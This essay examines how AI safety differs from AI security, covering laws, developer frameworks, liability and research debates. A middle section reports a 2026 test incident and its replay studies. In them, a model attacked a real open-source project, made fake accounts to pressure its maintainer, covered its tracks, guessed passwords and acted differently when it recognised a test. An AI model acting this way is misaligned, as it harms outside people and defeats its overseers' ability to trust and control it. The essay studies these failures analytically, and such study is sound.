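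Neither state specifies how secure model weights must be or how often a guardrail may fail, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The laws do make omissions easier to see, since a framework that didn't address the security of weights would break the rules.

### What the developers promise

Leading developers had begun to combine the two aims before these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, set standards both for releasing a model and for protecting its weights. Anthropic applied stricter versions of both standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It added filters aimed at requests for such help, along with more than 100 security controls.

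One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because a model's weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and Anthropic would have a better chance of noticing. The company said these protections were not designed to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

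The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly requires both protection against malicious users before release and security controls for the weights once a model reaches "High" capability in biology or hacking. It has separate safeguards for a model that might pursue its own aims.

Google DeepMind links the two most explicitly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends a level of protection for a model's weights for each dangerous capability, using a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. It recommends level 2 for models that can help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build others. Google DeepMind also notes that its security will do much less good if competitors leave equally capable models unprotected.

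The six sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Harmful behaviour without an attacker | Misuse | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assess loss of control and reduce the risk | Guardrails must withstand jailbreaks well enough | Name the expected attackers and protect against them |
| California | Publish how the developer manages the risk of a model evading control | Publish how it manages the risk of help with weapons | Publish how it protects unreleased weights |
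| New York, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Anthropic | Assess whether a model might sabotage work it is trusted with | Guardrails for biological and chemical weapons | Controls against most attackers, but not the strongest states |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against a model with aims of its own | Safeguards before release at "High" capability | Security controls at "High" capability |
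| Google DeepMind | Watch for models that could undermine human control | Safeguards matched to each dangerous capability | A recommended security level for each capability |

All six do well on the first of the paper's three requests, to state both aims, although at least one critic argues that the developers' frameworks deliver only security. They do less well on the second, to judge each measure separately with and without an adversary. The European code comes closest, since it calls for ordinary safety measures and then for evidence that they hold under attack. None of the six says much about the third, to watch for measures that help one aim and harm the other. Meng and colleagues checked whether training a model to be safer had also made it easier to extract private data, but a developer could follow all six without doing so.

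The six also concentrate on catastrophes. They would give little help to the company with the invoice assistant, because a payment to the wrong account would be far less than a billion dollars. No document credits Qi and colleagues with any of these rules, and the first versions of all three developers' frameworks came out before the paper or in the same month.

### Who pays when a guardrail fails?

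Qi and colleagues also expected the difference between safety and security to matter in court. They suggested that a company that releases a model with no guardrails may be liable for the harm, but if a user bypasses good guardrails, that deliberate act may break the causal link between the company and the injury.

The company's other argument is that the industry has no settled standard for resisting jailbreaks. This matters in a negligence claim because an injured person usually has to prove that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The paper quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what reasonableness would mean for "AI operational security".

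That argument has become somewhat weaker. Developers now publish what they do to resist jailbreaks, and the European code describes what regulators expect. An injured person's lawyer could use these documents to argue that a standard exists and that the company fell below it. The state laws don't settle the matter, because they provide for fines paid to the state, not compensation.

One American case shows how the paper's two examples can be hard to separate. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI answered in November that his misuse of the product had caused the harm, and that its terms forbid users from bypassing its protections. This is close to the defence that the paper predicted. But OpenAI had acknowledged that its guardrails could become less reliable in long conversations.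 A distressed teenager who keeps talking to a chatbot is hardly an adversary in the paper's sense, and a guardrail that weakens over the conversation looks more like a safety failure than a security breach.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation and about what they could have foreseen, so a developer can still blame a user who bypassed its guardrails. That argument may be harder to win now than in 2024, because jailbreaks have become so common that a court could well find them foreseeable. A foreseeable act is less likely to break the causal link.

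European law departs further from the paper's prediction. A new directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product was defective. If it was, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced even if a third party also contributed to the damage. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness.

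A European harmed by a jailbroken model might therefore win a case that an American would lose. She would still have to show that a model is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, if it can be jailbroken. That is uncertain because every model on the market has been jailbroken at some point. The directive also excludes pure information from its definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a software fault or only bad information. If the injured person jailbroke the model herself, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

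## Does the distinction hold when the AI system itself attacks?

The legal arguments over jailbreaks assume that the attacker is a person. Qi and colleagues assume this too, defining security as protection from "malicious external actors" and listing uncontrolled AI among long-term safety concerns. In July 2026, during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI model attacked a real software project much as a human criminal might, although nobody had told it to.

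### What happened in July 2026

AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, working alone over many steps, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the testers had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people.

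AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

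The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. It added that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Faulty test instructions were part of the cause, because in some runs they made the task look impossible within the rules. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since the model sometimes acted the same way with workable instructions. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

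### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the most serious run in a simulator with no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

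With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit ban therefore made a large difference, and AISI had given no such instruction in July. But even occasional violations of a ban are worrying, and 25 runs are too few to estimate their rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

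Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depended partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

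The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

### Three ways to classify it

Whether the July attack was a matter of safety or security depends on how one decides.

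| Classified by | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What was at risk | An outside project; nobody had tampered with Anthropic's model | Security for the project, safety for Anthropic |
| Who intended it | No person did | Safety, unless a model can be an adversary |
| What would have caught it | Traffic monitoring and code review did; tests of the model's behaviour could have given warning | Both |

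#### By what was at risk

Under the paper's definitions, whether the attack was a safety or a security problem depends on whose system one means. It was a security incident for the outside project because someone tried to tamper with its code, and the maintainer faced the same problem whether a criminal or an AI model was running the fake accounts. It was also a safety failure for Anthropic because its model tried to do something harmful to people outside the company.

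The institute's position is less clear. AISI declared a "security incident", but its August report says that no agent attacked its systems. In the paper's terms, AISI's main failure was therefore one of safety, because its test put strangers at risk. There may also have been a security problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer.

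#### By who intended it

Mythos 5 used fake identities and changed its story when someone got suspicious, which doesn't usually happen in an accident. It also changed tactics when it met resistance, as an adversary in the paper's sense would. Sorting failures into accidents and attacks according to human intent would still make this an accident, because nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted the attack.

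It is harder to say whether the AI system acted deliberately against a real person. In its written reasoning, it often described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found many of its justifications for this plainly invalid. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid justifications they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue.

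The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check. They also acknowledge that they can't verify a model's account of its own reasons. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 "intended" to harm anyone, or whether the word applies to it.

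The motive may not matter much to someone choosing defences. An AI model can adapt to defences without malice, so its past failure rate is a poor guide to future failures. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area for people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity. They could cover the July case by dropping the words "malicious" and "external" from their description of who might attack a system.

#### By what would have caught it

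Ordinary security practice stopped the attack. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, the maintainer reviewed the code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. None of them needed to know that an AI model was responsible or why it was attacking.

A safety tester who only asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack the maintainer would often have got a reassuring answer and missed the problem. A test of what the model does, such as the 100 simulated challenges, would have shown a high average failure rate without anyone having to search for a jailbreak.

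That kind of test may be getting less reliable. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of those runs. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. If so, their failure rate in tests would not predict their failure rate in use. Security researchers have always had this problem with human attackers, who can behave well while they are being watched and attack later.

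### Is "AI safety" really security?

Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that people who say a model has "gone rogue" mistake the source of its behavior. Singhal says a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Other people set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it gets. When the model crosses a limit, Singhal argues, it has reached a situation that the people who set the limit did not foresee.

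The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Singhal says that developers' safety frameworks encourage this mistake. In his terms, the frameworks provide security, because they enforce boundaries the developers drew themselves, but they don't establish safety, which would require showing that society would tolerate the remaining risk.

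| Contrast | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The risk that society is willing to tolerate | A policy that the system's owner writes |
| Scope | The whole system, including its users and foreseeable misuse | The boundaries in the policy, often around one component |
| End state | Reached when the remaining risk is tolerable, though people must reassess it as conditions change | None against attackers who adapt; the owner chooses what is good enough |

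Singhal illustrates the distinction between safety and security with guns. A gun in a locked safe is secure if only its owner can open the safe. A society is safe if people don't fire guns at each other, and that depends on its laws, training and norms.

Singhal's first contrast, reference, differs most from the paper. Qi and colleagues would count training Mythos 5 not to harm strangers as a safety measure, because it protects people outside the system. Singhal would count it as a security measure as long as Anthropic alone decides how much training is enough. He fills a gap, since the paper never says who should decide how much harm is acceptable.

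He also notes that California's law counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident. As he describes it, that provision would not seem to apply to Mythos 5's deception of a stranger in July, even though the stranger was the one at risk.

But the owner doesn't always write the security policy. Governments set security requirements for nuclear plants and medical devices. A company can also set its own limit for accidents, as the company with the invoice assistant did. It is clearer to ask separately who sets a standard and what it protects than to use "safety" and "security" to indicate who sets it.

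The second contrast, scope, fits the July test well. Mythos 5 did not connect itself to the internet, turn off its own filters or write the faulty instructions. AISI acknowledged that its design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Studying the model alone would not have revealed this. The finding is consistent with the paper's definitions if "system" means the model together with the people and software around it.

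Still, the replays show that some of the problem was in the model. Given the same task and the same kinds of summary, Mythos 5 continued attacking and Opus 5.5 did not, although Anthropic made both. Singhal accepts that a model can be a cause of what happens, and would presumably trace the difference to decisions Anthropic made in training. That helps to decide who is responsible, but someone would still have to study the models to find out which decisions mattered.

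On the third contrast, end state, Singhal largely agrees with the paper about security, since he also expects attackers to keep finding new methods. His account of safety works less well for AI agents than for aircraft, where regulators can name a tolerable failure rate and engineers can estimate whether a design meets it. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, nobody can be sure the remaining risk has fallen to the level society chose.

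Singhal presents the contrasts as tools for analysing the frameworks, and he accepts that engineers can secure a whole system, not just one component. His claim is about what to call the developers' measures, not how well they work. The strongest objection he considers is that the frameworks already assess the risks of deploying a model. He replies that the developer still chooses which risks to count, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This is a good argument for having outsiders make those judgements, but it doesn't depend on whether the frameworks are called "safety".

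### One incident under both objectives

A defender of the paper can reply that it presents safety and security as two objectives to pursue, not as categories for sorting events, so one event can be a failure of both. In the paper's account, a security failure comes first and leads to a safety failure.

The order was reversed in July, when a safety failure in Anthropic's model led to an attack on somebody else's security. The code could have harmed the project's users if the maintainer had accepted it. So one system's security can depend on another's safety, as well as the other way round.

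AISI and Anthropic each treated the incident as both an alignment problem and a security problem, and neither had to choose between the two. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as "an additional dimension" of an event that AISI had already investigated as a security incident. Anthropic discussed the July test and three similar incidents under the title *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

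The reply convincingly defends the two objectives, but not the paper's usual threat models. A security team that expects malicious outsiders may not consider the company's own AI agent a possible attacker, and a safety team that expects accidents may not test whether the agent would invent a false identity. Both teams could do their jobs as the paper describes them and still miss what happened in July.

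The invoice company's table of harms has the same gap, because its only two columns are for accidental and adversarial causes. Suppose the company tells its assistant to clear every overdue invoice by Friday, and the assistant forges the finance director's approval to get a large payment through. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and it hasn't misread anything, so the forgery belongs in neither column.

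Singhal cites an approach by the safety researchers Young and Leveson that starts with the losses an organisation can't accept, then identifies the constraints that would prevent them. The company's table already starts with harms, so it needs only a third column for what the assistant might do on its own to finish a task.

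## How did other researchers respond?

Few researchers have criticised the paper directly. Those who have since written about AI safety and security have mostly offered their own definitions, and some don't mention Qi and colleagues at all. The most useful objections to the two-part scheme come from people working on related questions, such as how the meaning of "safety" changes and why AI ethics and AI safety have diverged.

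Qi and colleagues released their paper as a preprint, without waiting for a journal or conference to review it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where one of the coauthors worked, lists it as a technical report from 2024. The closest successor is *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, which Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University wrote in June 2025. They cite the earlier paper for the observation that the two fields developed separately and use their terms inconsistently, the claim that security is often a precondition for safety, and the call for unified risk management. But they don't adopt its definitions.

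A single successor is little evidence of how the field as a whole has read the paper. Singhal criticises developers' frameworks for providing security under the name of safety, but doesn't cite the paper. Zhao's *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) doesn't cite it either, although both works rely on the same distinction between safety and security.

### A checksum and a secret key

Lin, Sun and Shroff explain the difference between safety and security with the example of a message that Alice sends Bob over a network, telling him to pay £120.

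Alice can guard against interference on the line by sending a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. In a very simple version, she adds up the digits of £120 and sends the total, 3, along with the message. If interference turns £120 into £720, Bob gets a total of 9 and knows that something went wrong. Real networks use a more thorough calculation called a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. Alice sends the checksum S = CRC(m) with her message m, and Bob checks whether CRC(m′) = S, where m′ is the message he received.

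A checksum fails against Eve, who wants Bob to pay too much. Anyone can calculate one, so she changes the amount to £920 and the checksum to 11, and Bob's check succeeds. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on the message, m, and on a secret key, k, that only she and Bob know. Bob repeats the calculation with the same key. Eve can still change the amount, but without the key she can't work out the code for £920.

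The example explains well why a defence that copes with accidents may be worthless against an attacker. But it makes the two problems look easier to separate than they are in AI. The authentication code also detects interference, so Alice could use it for both purposes. She might still prefer the checksum when tampering is unlikely, because she and Bob wouldn't have to share a secret first.

Neither check helps if Alice meant to write £102 but typed £120. Lin, Sun and Shroff treat mistakes in specifying what a system should do as safety problems, but their example includes no tool for catching them. A public chatbot also has nothing like the key, so the developer can't check a code to tell honest users from attackers, who type into the same window.

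### Drawing the line by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", and security as resilience to "intentional attacks" on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Qi and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by what needs protection, which is the outside world for safety and the system itself for security. The two approaches usually classify a problem the same way. Under both, a self-driving car's failure to handle a sudden downpour is a safety problem, and someone sending it false GPS signals is a security problem.

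They can disagree when a criminal simply asks a model for help. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for altering a cheque in each of these cases.

| What the user does | Classified by what needs protection | Classified by intent |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks how forgers alter cheques | Safety | Safety |
| A forger asks the same question in the same words | Safety | Unclear |
| The forger uses a jailbreak to get the answer | Security, and also safety if someone loses money | Security |

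In the second case, the harm would fall on outsiders and nobody has tampered with the model, so the paper lists refusing requests for help with unlawful activities under safety. The definitions based on intent leave the case in doubt, because the forger wants the harm, which makes it hardly unintended, but he hasn't attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. The summary of chatbot problems by Lin, Sun and Shroff doesn't settle the matter, since it puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing "intentional misuse" for writing malicious code under security.

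The novelist and the forger also send the same words. A tester can't sort prompts by their possible senders' intentions, but she can see which ones contain a jailbreak. The paper's distinction is therefore easier to use when designing tests.

Intent matters more for choosing defences, since someone who means harm will probably try again after a refusal. Qi and colleagues consider intent separately, when they discuss threat models. This lets an assessor record the forger's plain request as harm that a malicious person caused to outsiders, without having to decide whether it belongs to safety or security.

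The paper's distinction between safety and security also has a gap. If an engineer accidentally deletes the only copy of a model's weights, the accident fits neither definition well, because no malicious actor was involved and the main victim is the developer. Lin, Sun and Shroff include harm to "institutions" under safety, which would cover it.

They also describe how safety flaws can cause security problems within a single system, whereas Qi and colleagues mostly describe the reverse. For example, an attacker could exploit a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation, and a model that is too trusting is easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. Fixing such a flaw may create a new weakness, which someone then exploits. They call this an "adversarial cycle" and conclude that developers have to keep reassessing both kinds of risk.

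Arguello, in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, also distinguishes safety from security by intent. She argues that the current focus on safety leaves intentional threats unaddressed, and she particularly worries about models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can switch them off once malicious people have them. Qi and colleagues would put much of this harm under safety, because a criminal doesn't need to attack a model that is freely available. They still reach much the same practical conclusion as Arguello, that governments have to plan for both accidents and attacks.

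### Does it matter which words people use?

Other writers draw the boundary between safety and security in still different places. Chang and colleagues at Cisco complain that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently. They include accountability in AI security, while *Security-First AI* (2025) lists it under AI safety. If an organization's security team followed *Security-First AI* and its safety team followed the Cisco report, each team would conclude that accountability was the other's job.

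Qi and colleagues think people can work around such disagreements by stating their aims. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks researchers also need separate words. In Chinese, *anquan* usually covers both ideas. Zhao proposes keeping it for safety and using *anbao*, which already refers to protecting people and institutions, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official titles, and authors could explain the new term when they first use it.

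Zhao mainly argues that context can make the meaning clear in a single conversation, but not in forms, checklists and databases that have one category for both safety and security. Suppose the developer of a self-driving car claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker who got past the check on software updates could alter how the car detects objects, and the claim would no longer hold. Reviewers who see only an *anquan* problem may ask whether the list of hazards is complete, without asking who might tamper with an update or how the car verifies it.

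This is hypothetical, like the paper's scenario about legislators, but it is more precise about which questions the reviewers would miss. An English form with a single box for "AI safety" could cause the same problem.

Zhao also answers the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Doctors, Zhao notes, distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments even though these affect one another, and couldn't study the connections otherwise. Lin, Sun and Shroff would presumably agree, since they want separate definitions of safety and security and a unified assessment.

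### The meaning of "safety" keeps growing

Even a definition that everyone accepted might change over time. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has gradually come to cover more kinds of harm and milder harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for this kind of change. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by a child against someone less powerful. People later applied the word to new kinds of behaviour, such as aggression by adults at work or in online messages, and to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts.

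Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people who discuss AI have added systemic injustice and human extinction as new kinds of harm, and have also lowered the threshold for what counts as harm. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury, but AI safety now includes lesser effects on mental wellbeing.

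They attribute much of this to the technology. A nuclear power station has fairly clear boundaries, and its engineers understand how most failures would happen. A chatbot can adapt its replies to a lonely or anxious user and do the same for millions of others, so it can cause harm that earlier safety engineers had little reason to consider.

*Building Trust* (2024) separates security from safety much as the paper does, but broadens safety to include environmentally sustainable AI, because AI can damage the environment. By Fearnley and Habli's baseline, this is less of a departure than it sounds, since safety engineering was already concerned with environmental harm.

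Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the growth is good or bad overall. In general, a broader concept of harm helps people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also trivialise the most serious cases.

This history supports the paper's request for explicit aims. If "safety" can refer to extinction, unfair hiring or a user's low mood, a government that promises "safety testing" has told the public very little. Naming safety and security won't be enough. The government also has to list the harms it means, because much of the growth in what these terms cover has been within "safety".

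The same history makes the paper's reference framework less likely to last, since new products will cause harms that aren't on its lists. An agency can still define its terms for one law or test and revise them for the next. The paper's request to state aims therefore seems likely to outlast its definitions.

The meaning of "security" could narrow at the same time. The European code and the American state laws particularly emphasize protecting developers' model weights. If people came to use "AI security" mainly to mean that, they might overlook attacks on the AI products that everyone else uses.

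### Where does ethics belong?

AI ethics researchers study matters such as fairness, accountability and who benefits from a system. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how far ethics researchers have separated from AI safety researchers.

They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove those that weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both.

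Next, they looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%, so contact between the fields seems to depend heavily on a few people.

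The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have a joint paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Some of the separation therefore follows from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors, and comparing their results with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels or the links doesn't remove this effect. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. One stray term was enough to put an author in this mixed group, so the figure doesn't prove that half of them work in both fields, but it doesn't suggest two closed camps either.

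The study helps explain one objection to the paper, that dividing AI risk into safety and security leaves out ethics. Qi and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since they count perpetuating bias among the harms that safety should prevent and include respect for minority groups under alignment. But according to Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics researchers also explain failures differently. Safety researchers often blame a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the goal serves. Adding "bias" to a list of safety problems doesn't answer that question.

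Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants. A safety tester might check whether it gives equally qualified men and women the same score, and a security tester might check whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding text in their applications. An ethics researcher might ask whether the employer should rank people this way, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. The system could pass both tests without anyone considering the ethics researcher's questions.

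Qi and colleagues leave such questions to other communities, but governments may not prioritise them. Axios reports that at the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration emphasising an "ethical" approach to AI.

Roytburg and Miller also describe a dispute over priorities. Some critics of AI safety think that work on extinction risk takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers on the other side find that calls for "justice" can be too vague to build into a model. Safety and security researchers seem to disagree more about how to test for harms than about which harms matter, so they may find it easier to cooperate.

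### Are safety and security researchers separate too?

Roytburg and Miller's study doesn't measure the separation between safety and security that the paper is about. They treat AI security as a field related to safety, so they may have labelled some security researchers "safety". Only one of their 12 conferences has security in its title, and they didn't include the main computer-security conferences.

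Qi and colleagues give examples to support their claim that safety and security researchers form separate communities. One is the National Science Foundation's refusal to fund work on adversaries under its safety programme. Another is a 2021 workshop on security and safety in machine learning, whose organisers noted the differences between the two communities and called for collaboration. The workshop is evidence that the communities were somewhat separate, but also that people were already trying to bring them closer. Funding doesn't always follow the division. Lin, Sun and Shroff acknowledge support from a "Safety Science" award for a paper that is half about security.

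Zhao cites some related evidence from outside AI, in a systematic review of research on critical infrastructure and computer-controlled machinery. The reviewers found that work on the relationship between safety and security was growing quickly. Most of it dealt with the effect of security on safety, and the field still lacked models that explicitly represented how the two affect each other. This suggests that engineers in those areas have begun to connect the subjects, though it doesn't show how often safety and security specialists work together.

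A direct measurement for AI should be possible, because Roytburg and Miller published their code and data. Researchers could replace the ethics terms with security terms and add the main security conferences. For each link between two authors, they could label each author using only the papers written without the other. This would remove the built-in separation, and the measurement would be much better evidence than a few examples.

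### A lawyer asks engineers for help

In *For Policy's Sake*, a post that was on the forum LessWrong by April 2025, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company asked engineers and researchers how to use the terms "safety" and "security". The lawyer suggested using "safety" for protecting people from AI and "security" for protecting AI from malicious people, which is close to the paper's proposal.

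The post applies this distinction to the European Union's AI Act. It places the articles on transparency and human oversight under safety, and describes the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as the core of the security obligations. That article is hard to classify, because accuracy in ordinary use would be a safety matter under the paper's definitions. The lawyer also puts stopping an AI agent from copying itself under security, while Qi and colleagues list the loss of control over AI under safety.

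The lawyer feared that regulators would put safety and security in one category and neglect research on alignment and on how models work internally. That was nearly the reverse of Qi and colleagues' worry that legislators would hear "safety" and forget about attackers. In a comment below the post, the lawyer wrote that most policymakers they had spoken to thought alignment was "some sort of security ideal". This is one person's impression, but the lawyer gives feedback on European rules, and it suggests that policymakers can overlook either safety or security when they focus on the other.

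The lawyer expected engineers to object that they often work on safety and security at the same time, and that rigid categories could discourage cooperation. Hardly any commenters discussed this. Most gave advice on writing shorter posts and attracting more readers. One was unsure how clearer terms would make an AI catastrophe less likely. The lawyer replied that regulators might otherwise treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter, even when its purpose was to keep people from getting hurt.
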